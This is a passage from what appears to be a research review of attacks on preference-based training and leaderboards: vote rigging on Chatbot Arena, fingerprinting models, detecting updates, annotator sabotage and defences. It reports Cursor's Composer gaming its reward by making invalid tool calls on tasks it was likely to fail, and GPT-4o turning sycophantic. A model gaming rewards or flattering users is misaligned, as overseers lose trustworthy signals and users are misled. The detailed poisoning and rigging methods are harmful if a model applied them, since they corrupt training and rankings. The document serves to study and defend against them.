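Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and ran all their experiments offline. In a note published with the paper in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. That is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a few hundred votes spread over many accounts would be hard to notice.

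### How a vote moves a model that isn't in the comparison

An attacker who waits for the target to appear wastes almost every comparison. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the other comparisons too. This works because the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together.

Suppose there are four models, T, A, B and R. T has met A ten times, A has met B ten times, and B has met R ten times. Each pair split its wins five to five, and no other pair has met, so all four models have the same score. A voter then prefers A to B in an eleventh comparison. With six wins to five, the formula puts A ahead of B by log(6/5), or about 0.18. T stays level with A, and R stays level with B, because their records against each other are still even. T is therefore now 0.18 ahead of R, although neither was in that comparison.

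On the real leaderboard, most models have thousands of votes, so one new vote has a tiny effect on models outside the comparison. But an attacker who can identify both models in every comparison can vote for whichever result helps the target model most, and these effects add up over many votes.

### What each kind of information is worth

Min and colleagues used their simulations to measure how much the attacker's information matters. They varied whether the attacker had the full record of past votes or only the public scores, whether the models' names were visible, how often the target appeared, and whether other people were voting at the same time.

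The table below shows three of the strategies compared and the average number of places each gained for target models that started around 92nd of 129. The first attacker has every past vote and recalculates the whole ranking for each possible choice. The second has only the public scores and estimates the effect of each choice with a simpler rule, which changes the scores of only the two models being compared. The third votes only when the target appears.

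| Condition | All past votes | Public scores only | Votes only on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names visible, no other voters | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Names hidden in 10% of comparisons | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Names hidden in 30% | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Names hidden in 50% | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Target appears half as often | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Target never appears | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 20,000 votes from other people | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 100,000 votes from other people | 10 | 8 | 4 |

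In the first condition, each attacker cast 20,000 votes. The third strategy gained five places with those votes, and either of the first two gained as many with only 5,000. Models near the top were harder to move. On 22 other models, most of them ranked much higher, the first two strategies gained only about two places on average.

Hiding names did the most to protect the ranking. With half of them hidden, the attacker that had every past vote lost more than half of its gain and did worse than the one that had only public scores. Min and colleagues suggest this was because the better-informed attacker added its own votes to the record and used it to plan later votes, so misidentifying a model also spoiled the attacker's later choices. The other attacker kept using the original scores. When the researchers had it update them with its simple rule, the scores became full of errors and it did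 much worse, sometimes worse than the attacker that voted only on the target.

Other people's votes made little difference, even when they outnumbered the attacker's by five to one. They came from the same historical record as the existing ranking and presumably mostly confirmed it. A sudden change in what honest voters preferred might have hindered the attacker more.

The rows on how often the target appears show what happens when a rarer target gives the attacker fewer opportunities. Min and colleagues describe these tests as hiding Arena's sampling rates, but none of the three strategies uses those rates to choose a vote, so the tests don't measure how much an attacker would gain from knowing that the target had become rare.

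The full voting record helped the attacker more in a smaller and more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The attacker had to identify the models with a classifier, which was right about 79% of the time on new prompts. Four target models rose by about five places on average when the attacker had every past vote, and by fewer than three when it had only the public scores. They rose by fewer than two when the attacker recognised the target perfectly but voted only when the target appeared.

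Even the weaker of those attackers has an advantage over annotators, because Arena publishes scores that summarise everyone's votes, while AI companies are not known to show annotators a summary of their colleagues' labels.

### What Arena has changed

Before the research, Arena already limited how quickly people could vote, screened out bots and looked for malicious users. By January 2025 it was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. These measures make it harder for an attacker to create accounts and cast votes, but not to recognise the models. Neither team tested the new checks against real attackers.

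Huang and colleagues also proposed looking for people whose votes differ from normal preferences. This works less well if the attacker can copy those preferences from the public leaderboard. Huang and colleagues therefore tried adding random errors to the published scores. Larger errors made attackers easier to detect but also made the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past records, but their two strongest attacks still raised the target model six or seven places under the strictest version of this filter.

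Arena has also published rankings that correct for the length and style of answers, and later for their tone. Min and colleagues' attacks still raised the target model by about four places on average in the smaller simulation when the ranking corrected for length.

The attacks have improved too. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a small language model to recognise one target. To make the task harder, they also trained an imitation of the target and used weakened versions of the imitation as decoys. They then simulated attacks on a ranking built from about 140,000 comparisons that Arena released in July 2025. Moving Llama 4 Scout from 45th place to first took 64,700 comparisons with the new detector and 85,200 with word counts. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first took 22,200 with either method. Voting against the three top-ranked models whenever the attacker recognised them helped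 o3 more than the choice of detector did. Without those votes, the climb took 45,800 comparisons.

### When identity matters in training

An attacker on Arena votes according to which model wrote each answer. In training, the label applies to the text, so an attacker who wants a policy to recommend a certain product can prefer whichever answer recommends it, even if another company's model wrote it. When both answers are sampled from the same policy with the same settings, the same model wrote both, and no detector could distinguish them by source better than chance.

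Recognising which model wrote an answer matters more when a company uses annotators to choose between models. Before a public release, Meta compares the new version with the previous one, in a process much like a small private Arena. An annotator who recognised the new version could vote for or against it regardless of quality, but would have to distinguish two versions that might be only weeks apart.

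There is a limit to how well anyone can do this from a single answer. If the answer is equally likely to come from either of two policies, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + d/2,

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never give the same answer.

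A reader who relies on one clue will usually guess less accurately than this limit allows. Meta's version 2 broke its characters' instructions 4 percentage points more often than version 3. Someone who guessed "version 2" whenever an answer broke the instructions, and "version 3" otherwise, would be right 52% of the time. With versions 2 and 8, which are much further apart, the same method would be right 60% of the time.

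The true limit on recognition accuracy may be far higher. In Anthropic's early work, training changed the probabilities of answers so much that someone who could calculate them could usually identify the trained model from one answer. Annotators can't calculate them, so in practice their accuracy depends on how much of the difference shows in the words.

### Telling versions apart from text

Cho and Kim's results include three pairs of related models. Each test gave the detector one answer from the target model and one from another model, and it had to identify the target's, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares the detector's accuracy when the other model was related to the target with the range of its accuracy across the ten unrelated models.

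| Target and related model | Word counts: related | Word counts: unrelated | Trained detector: related | Trained detector: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5 | 63.5% | 82.5–89.8% | 91.5% | 92.0–97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 81.8% | 86.3–91.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 60.5–77.5% | 74.0% | 74.0–99.0% |

Word counts were much less reliable for telling the two Claude models apart than for telling Claude from its competitors. The trained detector recovered most of the loss, so the text still contained differences that word counts missed. GPT-4o was harder to tell from its smaller version even with the trained detector, although a general-purpose language model given a few examples reached 87%.

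These pairs are still easier to tell apart than neighbouring checkpoints. The two Claude models came out about seven months apart, compared with a few weeks for Meta's successive versions, and the other pairs differ in size or capability. Cho and Kim also had the commercial models always output the most probable next word, which removes most of the random variation between answers. A company that collects preference pairs usually wants that variation, since it needs two different answers to the same prompt.

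Someone who can ask a model many questions has a better chance of recognising it. LLMmap, also described in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight specially written prompts. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked models for one word, with prompts such as "Name a sound". Models often give the same answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. The method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of tests when it had one answer to each of 40 questions, but in only 28.1% when it had answers to five.

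*DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on 115 models, including several from the same families. The method compares four answers to each of 20 prompts with stored answers from every candidate. It identified the exact model 81% of the time, but accuracy fell to 41% in the fifth of cases where the candidates were most similar.

All these experiments used models that companies had already released. No published test appears to have used successive checkpoints from one run of preference training, so the accuracy for a pair like Meta's versions 2 and 3 is unknown. Given the 41% figure, it could be low even with 80 answers and a computer to compare them.

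### What else can look like a new version

A company can change a model's answers without changing the model, for example by adjusting a common setting called *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. Hu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more, by their measure, than switching to another model from the same family. An annotator who noticed the difference could easily mistake it for a new checkpoint.

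Parikh found a similar case in a commercial service that claimed to run Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, but gave answers closer to those of its predecessor, Kimi K2, apparently because the provider had switched off the model's reasoning, the text it normally writes before answering. The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) compared the same models on different hosts. In 10 of 34 cases, a model's answers differed more between hosts than the answers of some pairs of different models did.

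An attacker also needs labelled examples. On Arena, anyone can collect them from a released model, and the site names both models after each vote. An annotator may never learn which answers came from a new checkpoint. Without examples of a new model, a detector tends to mistake it for a known one. When Hu and colleagues set their method to accept about 95% of answers from known models, it also accepted 83.5% of unknown models as known ones. Adding a classifier reduced this to 52.2%.

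Meta's interactive annotators have the best chance of overcoming these problems, because they write their own prompts and probably see the newest version. They could compare its answers with ones they remembered or had saved from the previous version. But each character has its own instructions, which also affect the wording. In Parikh's tests, a single sentence that gave the model a name and a friendly manner lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. Meta's characters have longer descriptions, so a fair comparison would need the same character under both versions.

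## Update timing and visible changes in behaviour

An attacker who can't recognise a new checkpoint from its wording may still find out when it arrived, because companies announce some updates and outsiders can detect many of the others. But the date is of limited use unless the attacker also knows whether the model's behaviour has changed since the update and whether their own labels caused the change. Both are much harder to establish than the date, and the difficulty depends partly on the length of a round.

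### How long a round takes

The shortest published rounds are at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and gather enough feedback for another training step.

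Every user of Cursor's Tab rates its suggestions by accepting or rejecting them, usually without thinking about it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted therefore scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above 25%, so training discourages suggestions less likely than that to be accepted. Under this rule, one insincere acceptance outweighs two honest rejections and exactly cancels three. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

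Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, gets a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. Software in the editor first turns people's responses to Composer's work into training signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards, and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint. A Cursor product page that covers the later Composer 2.5 still describes several checkpoint releases a day.

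Because of these tests, some rounds may end without a release, and Cursor doesn't say how often that happens. A user who sees no change after five hours can't tell whether Cursor rejected the new checkpoint or released one that differs too little to notice.

Meta's rounds are much longer, with versions 12 to 41 days apart. The seven-day A/B test alone takes longer than 30 of Composer's fastest cycles combined. OpenAI made major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, even less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each combined many small changes that the company had tested separately.

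| Product | Time between versions | What users contribute | Described checks before full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | None described |
| Cursor Composer | As little as 5 hours | Responses to the model's work | Test suites |
| Meta's AI characters | 12 to 41 days | Prompts, reactions, behaviour in A/B tests | Automated tests, red-team review, seven-day A/B test |
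| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | About ten weeks between major updates | Ratings, choices between answers, behaviour in A/B tests | Test suites, expert testers, safety tests, small A/B test |

### More rounds, but a small share of each

A typical round at Meta lasts 25 days. In that time, Cursor could release 120 Composer checkpoints, which would give an attacker targeting Composer up to 120 chances to look at the result and change tactics. An attacker targeting Meta would have one chance.

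A single user has very little influence on each update. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Someone who triggered one request every second for two hours would account for about 0.02% of them. By comparison, Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers in 2022 each supplied about 4% of the data. A heavy Composer user might have a larger share than a Tab user, since long coding tasks use a lot of text. A user who accounted for ten million tokens out of five billion would have a 0.2% share, though Cursor gives no exact total.

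A user who works steadily supplies the same fraction of the data in a two-hour round as in a month-long one. In a shorter round, though, the user can submit fewer labels and read fewer answers before the next checkpoint replaces the current one.

Each user's share of the data could grow if Cursor adapts Composer to particular organisations, an idea that Jackson and colleagues mention. In a company where 200 programmers used the model equally, each would supply 0.5% of the data.

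### Finding out that an update happened

Outsiders can detect an update cheaply if the company returns the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with each answer, as some companies do when a program queries their models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities with earlier ones. They used averages because the numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed. On models they had altered themselves, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents.

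They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, but few companies had said anything that could confirm them. The researchers asked four providers about changes they had spotted; two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities.

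*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which the two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the temperature at its minimum, a model picks the most probable token, so on most prompts it gives the same first token every time. On a tied prompt it sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of them stops appearing. When comparing an unchanged model with one fine-tuned for a single step, the method rated the fine-tuned model as more suspicious 87% of the time.

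In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found lasting changes on eight. One of these changed because the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, according to its public changelog.

Annotators and ordinary chatbot users can't apply either method directly because they can't see log probabilities or set the temperature. An attacker might query the same model through an API, but companies often serve a fixed version that way, and it may not be the checkpoint being used to collect preferences. The log-probability study found no changes on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints it followed.

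An attacker who could reliably detect model updates would still learn little from detecting one. A prompt as simple as "x" works as a test because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in the model, which slightly shifts its answers to almost every prompt. The test therefore detects an update whatever the company was trying to teach the model, and however little its behaviour has changed.

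### How many answers it takes to notice a change

To notice a change in a particular habit, such as recommending a certain product, the attacker has to count how often it occurs before and after the update. Suppose the true rates are p₁ and p₂. A standard approximation for the number of answers needed from each checkpoint is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 is for a test with a 5% significance level and 80% power. This test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, and detects a real change of the assumed size four times in five.

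The attacker needs about 430 answers from each checkpoint to detect the habit doubling from 5% to 10% of answers, and about 8,150 to detect a rise from 5% to 6%. Halving a small difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the formula squares that difference.

Small changes in behaviour are hard to detect, which is a serious problem for an attacker with a small share of the data. Suppose that someone who supplied 10% of the labels could raise a habit from 5% to 10% of answers, and that the effect shrinks in proportion to the share. Someone with 0.1% of the labels would then raise it from 5% to 5.05%, and detecting that increase would take about 3 million answers from each checkpoint. No experiment has established that effects shrink in proportion, but they would have to shrink far more slowly for one person to see their own influence.

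Changes that companies consider worthwhile can also be too small for an individual user to notice. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Cursor doesn't publish the starting rate, but if it was 80% and the figure is a relative increase, the new rate would be about 81.8%. A user would then need roughly 7,300 edits from each version to detect the improvement.

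Short rounds also leave an attacker little time to collect answers. Collecting 430 answers in five hours means getting one every 42 seconds, and collecting 8,150 means getting one every 2.2 seconds. Over 25 days, 430 answers is only about 17 a day. Short rounds therefore give an attacker many chances to adjust, but make it harder to know which adjustment to make.

Frequent checking creates false alarms too. An attacker who compared each Composer checkpoint with the one before it would make about 144 comparisons in a month, and at the 5% significance level about seven would show a change even if nothing had changed. Watching several habits at once would produce more false alarms. The attacker could instead compare this month's answers with last month's, since small changes are easier to see once they have built up, but the effects of other people's feedback and the company's own changes would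 have built up as well.

A change is easiest to notice on prompts that leave the model nearly undecided between two answers. Suppose training doubles the odds of one answer. If its probability was 50%, it rises to about 67%, and the attacker needs around 130 answers from each checkpoint to notice. If it was 1%, it rises to just under 2%, and the attacker needs about 2,400. The thumbs-up attack on Zephyr relied on prompts that left the model nearly undecided because votes have the most effect there, so the same prompts would also have been good for checking progress. But they would only show how answers to the attacker's own unusual prompt had changed. To find out whether other people would see any difference, the attacker would still have to test ordinary questions.

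### Why a visible change doesn't reveal its cause

An attacker could easily have misread one change in Meta's figures. The rate at which its characters broke their instructions fell in most versions but rose from 17.9% in version 4 to 22.2% in version 5. A person would have needed about 1,360 answers from each version to detect the rise. An annotator who had been rewarding disobedient answers, and had somehow collected that many, might have concluded that the attack was working. But the rate fell to 13.7% in version 6, and Nie and colleagues, who mention no sabotage, regard such temporary setbacks as a normal part of repeated training.

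Meta also made many changes that had little to do with any one annotator's rankings. During the project it switched to a different reinforcement learning method, added image generation, and wrote a program to remove overused phrases from the training data. On a set of difficult test prompts, the model had answered Hindi speakers in English 75% of the time, and new training data reduced this to 1.5%. A Hindi speaker could have noticed that change within a few answers without knowing who or what caused it.

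A habit can spread even when no rating favours it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise an answer's score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the rise to the model copying and then exaggerating the style of earlier turns in the conversations.

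Two of Composer's visible faults came from quirks in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, for example when trying to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid the penalty for failing by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training reinforced the habit. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. An attacker trying to make Composer less useful could have mistaken either fault for the result of their attack.

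To establish the cause of a change in behaviour, someone would have to train the same checkpoint twice, with and without the suspect labels, and compare the results. A company can do that, but an attacker sees only the released version. The comparison matters less when nobody else would teach the model the planted behaviour. If a model began to repeat an invented fact about an imaginary animal, the person who had been upvoting that fact would have good reason to think the votes had worked. A general change, such as a model becoming more agreeable or less careful, has many possible causes.

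### A contractor who chose the worst answers

One contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox about deliberately sabotaging the work by either choosing at random without paying attention or picking the worst answer. The contractor was unsure that this made much difference, but said that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". Cox does not indicate that the contractor ever checked a later model.

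Arithmetic supports the doubt. Suppose 300 people rate equal numbers of similar pairs, and 299 of them always choose the better answer. If the last person always chooses the worse one, the overall pull towards better answers falls by about 0.7%. If that person chooses at random, it falls by about 0.3%. Among 10,000 contractors, one person who always chose the worse answer would reduce it by only 0.02%. Real annotators disagree with one another, so the honest pull would be weaker than this, but the saboteur's effect would still be small in comparison.

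The contractor was also trying to make answers worse in general, so every honest label counteracted the sabotage. If a saboteur had a narrower aim, such as promoting one product, only labels from people who happened to rate answers about that product would counteract it.

All this comes from one anonymous person's account, which shows only that someone was willing to try. The contractor's method needed no information about the policy beyond the answers on the screen. The contractor also couldn't see how the labels were used, and so had no way to improve the method.

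### Tay

Attackers of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, by contrast, could see the effect of their messages almost immediately. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, and expected it to improve through conversation. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) attributes the offensive tweets that followed to a coordinated attack by a subset of users, who exploited a vulnerability within the first 24 hours. Microsoft took Tay offline. It had built filters and stress-tested the chatbot but had overlooked this attack.

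According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was parroting users within hours and eventually produced offensive messages of its own. When a chatbot repeats a user's words, the user can tell what caused the reply without statistics. Tay's replies were public, so other users could also see what had worked and copy it.

Microsoft's account of its Tay chatbot doesn't establish that attackers poisoned its training, though Tay is often used as an example of this. The company didn't say what the vulnerability was or whether the attack changed the model's weights. A chatbot can repeat offensive text from the current conversation without being trained on it. Tay is better evidence of what a group of attackers can do with immediate feedback. In a live training loop with reviewers, reward models and release tests, a label takes hours or weeks to have any effect, and by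 then it has been mixed with everyone else's labels.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

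In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

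OpenAI reported no attacker, and none is needed to explain the episode. But if a user had spent that spring upvoting flattery to make ChatGPT more sycophantic, the attack would have seemed to succeed on 25 April and fail five days later. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, that user's votes would almost certainly have made no difference to either event. The model's behaviour had changed several times within a week, and only the first change came from new training.

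OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but users noticed them. People who talk to a model every day are likely to notice large changes in tone, though they learn little about what caused them. Even OpenAI's explanation was tentative, although it knew everything that went into the update and could test each part separately.

### What knowing the date could allow

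An attacker who knew the dates of each round could concentrate their false votes in one. Suppose they can cast 500 false votes, and each round uses 100,000 votes. Casting all 500 in one round would supply 0.5% of its data, compared with 0.05% of each round's data if they spread the votes evenly over ten rounds.

Whether an attacker gains by concentrating votes in one update depends on how the effect grows with the attacker's share of the votes. If the effect is proportional to the share and lasts, ten small shares have the same total effect as one large one, and the attacker gains nothing by concentrating. Concentrating would help if small shares had no effect, if later training erased each small effect before the next was added, or if the attacker cared about one particular release. It would waste votes if the first few hundred produced most of the effect.

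The evidence conflicts on whether an attacker would gain by waiting for a round with few other votes. In the financial-news experiment on Zephyr, the number of false votes seemed to matter more than their share of the data, which would make waiting of little use. Rando and Tramèr found that the share mattered more, which would favour waiting. Both studies trained each model on a single fixed dataset, so neither tested the effect of choosing between rounds.

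In a fast loop, a user can take part without knowing the date, because each vote can go into whichever round is under way. Missing a deadline matters more at a company like Meta, whose batches of preference data in late 2024 were 25 to 41 days apart. But Meta trained each new reward model on all the data collected so far, so a label that missed the October batch could still count in November.

The dates of A/B tests might be more useful to an attacker than the dates of training. OpenAI tries each promising model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. In April 2025, some expert testers felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the test liked it. A hostile user in a small test group would have more influence on the decision to release a model than on a reward based on ratings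 from all ChatGPT users. But they would first have to be assigned to the group and realise they were in it. Coordinated attackers would face the same obstacle, since OpenAI chooses the users at random.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these uses of timing on a language model. In their review of earlier work, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) list several attacks on fixed preference datasets but only one on RLHF that learns from feedback as it arrives. That attack, on the 11-by-11 grid, followed the same rule throughout. Wang and Chaudhuri came closest to testing timing itself, but they studied simple learners, and their attackers knew the whole stream of data in advance, which is far more than anyone could learn from a release date.

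## What hiding information achieves and what it costs

Besides its release dates, a company can hide from annotators which model wrote an answer and what happened to their labels. It can also mix in answers from other models and control who gets which prompt. Companies already do some of these things, mostly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Researchers have measured some of the drawbacks, but most of the benefits for training data are supported only by argument.

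### Names and versions

Hiding a model's name helps most when the rater's choice determines which model wins. It did the most to protect the leaderboard in the simulations by Min and colleagues, and it would probably also help when a company compares models before a release.

Hiding which model wrote a text matters much less for training labels, which apply to the text regardless of its author. It also becomes less effective once the model is released, because anyone can then collect labelled examples of the model's style, as Huang and colleagues did.

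Hiding version numbers has almost no downside for the company, because annotators still see the same answers and the company still trains on the same labels. It is therefore worth doing even if it stops few attacks.

### Answers from other models

If some answers come from other models, annotators find it harder to learn the current policy's habits. Suppose a habit goes from 5% to 10% of the policy's answers between two checkpoints. An annotator who saw only the policy's answers would need about 430 from each checkpoint to detect the change. If half of the answers come from other models, which show the habit 5% of the time, the visible rate rises only to 7.5%, and the annotator needs about 1,470 from each checkpoint. None of the studies described here tested this on real annotators.

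Mixing doesn't stop an attacker from flipping labels by topic or length. It also stops working as a disguise once the public can prompt the new model directly.

The drawback is that the policy learns less from answers it didn't write. *CroCo* (2026) reports that EuroLLM-9B, an open European model, improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained with DPO on its own answers. When it was trained on answers from a different model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. Poor answers don't seem to explain the difference, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers.

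One reason may be that a policy rarely writes what other models write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared policies' own answers with other models' answers on 2,000 prompts. The policy gave its own answer the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that some errors arise only when a model continues from text it wrote itself. Training on other models' answers can improve how the policy ranks those answers while barely reducing these errors.

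*CroCo* replaced all of the policy's answers, so its result is a rough upper limit on how much partial mixing would harm training. Meta draws its comparison answers from a pool of policies, but Nie and colleagues try to keep the data close to what the current model writes. For instance, they rebuild the rejection-sampling examples with every update, although some come from a larger, 405-billion-parameter version of the deployed model. Answers from closely related models probably harm training less than answers from unrelated ones, but they also hide less because related models have many of the same tendencies.

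### Who gets which prompt

Random assignment stops annotators from seeking out the prompts they most want to corrupt. Project Lily comes close to random assignment, because contractors choose a task before they can see the prompt.

Sending each prompt to a randomly chosen colleague for ranking would help particularly against attacks that need control of both the prompt and the label, such as Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, which needed about 5% of the data. If the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers, attackers who make up 5% of the workforce can supply that much. With random assignment, an attacker's prompt reaches another attacker only 5% of the time, so attackers control both steps in 0.25% of the data. They would have to make up about 22% of the workforce to get back to 5%. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they assume that honest annotators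 correctly rank answers to prompts containing the backdoor trigger.

Random assignment still works after the model is public. Anyone can then ask the model about the target topic, but annotators still can't choose to label examples on that topic. Random assignment doesn't help with chatbot users, who rate answers to their own prompts.

The company loses some useful data by hiding information. Meta's interactive annotators deliberately steer conversations towards a character's weak points, which they couldn't do with someone else's finished transcript. Random assignment can also send specialised questions to people who don't understand them. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 46% of workers said that, at least several times a week, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Assigning prompts at random within each speciality would avoid making this worse, but it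 would give an attacker with the right qualification a larger share of the prompts on that subject.

### Late and batched updates

Fewer updates give attackers fewer chances to adjust, and a release that combines many changes makes it harder for them to work out which change caused which effect.

However, batching can make the total change easier to see. Suppose a habit rises by half a percentage point in each of ten rounds, from 5% to 10%. An attacker who could compare the first two checkpoints would need about 31,000 answers from each to notice the first step. If the company releases only the tenth checkpoint, the attacker needs about 430 answers each from the old and new versions. The attacker learns sooner that something has changed but can't tell in which round it happened.

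Delay would not have stopped any of the attacks on language models in the experiments described here, because the label flips, the backdoor and the thumbs-up votes all followed rules that the attacker could set in advance. Delay defends against adaptive attackers, and the case for it comes from simulations of much simpler learners.

The drawbacks of a delay are better documented than its benefits, at least when the delay also stops raters from seeing new answers. Ratings at Meta became outdated within weeks, and a month's delay would defeat the purpose of Cursor's rapid retraining.

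Meta could delay the public release and let annotators rate the new checkpoint in the meantime. Its training data would stay fresh, and ordinary users would see each change later. But the annotators, who influence the reward more directly, would still see each change early. A company that learns mainly from its users doesn't have this option.

### The fate of a label

Annotators might learn whether the company used their labels, how often colleagues agreed with them, or what score the reward model gave each answer. An attacker could use any of this to find out which false labels get through. In the simulations by Sasnauskas and colleagues, attackers who could use the learner's past choices often did more damage.

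Hiding only the internal numbers may achieve little. The black-box attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* came close to matching a white-box one by observing the learners' behaviour. A public chatbot shows its behaviour to everyone, so the company can withhold the scores and still reveal most of what such an attacker wants. An annotator would still find it hard to link that behaviour to their own labels.

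The company also has difficulty telling how one annotator's labels affected the model. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers pool each annotator's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, then judge the resulting model on dozens of measures. They consider it nearly impossible to assess one annotator reliably from the final model alone. So a company that refuses to tell annotators what their labels did to the model usually doesn't know itself.

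The organization collecting the labels knows whether it rejected a label and whether other annotators disagreed with it. Sharing this would let honest annotators correct misunderstandings. One worker in the Communications Workers of America survey asked how anyone could improve without knowing why their work had been rejected.

### Secret checks on annotators

Companies also hide how they check annotators. These secrets are easier to keep than secrets about the model, whose style becomes public at release and is hard to change. A company can keep a test question private and replace it the next day.

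OpenAI's suppliers don't tell annotators why they suspect them of letting AI do their work. The document Cox obtained, written for contractors who review other contractors' work, says: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." It explains that people who know what reviewers look for can hide it more easily. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and they may not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. Cox reports no equivalent instructions for reviewers who suspect deliberate sabotage.

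A more obvious way to check annotators is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu and colleagues show why this takes so many labels. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

(1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how strongly the two would agree if both were careful. If careful workers agree with the expert 63% of the time, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with its researchers, c is 0.26. Someone who was careful on only 80% of pairs would then agree with the expert 60.4% of the time. By a standard calculation, it would take about 2,750 checked labels to detect that difference reliably.

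A better test would take account of how one-sided opinion is on each pair. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of labels any test would need, even if the tester knew exactly how the whole population would vote on every pair. On three of four real datasets, the minimum was still roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator. They assume that an annotator labels about 1,000 pairs a week. A company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of each annotator's labels might as well have the experts do the labelling.

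The proposed alternative is to show an annotator some pairs twice and check whether the labels match. The expected agreement rate is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of pairs the annotator labels carefully and δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats their choice 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. About 90 repeated pairs would be enough to distinguish these two annotators. The company doesn't need an expert for this check, and it works even if annotators have different tastes.

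### Questions with known answers

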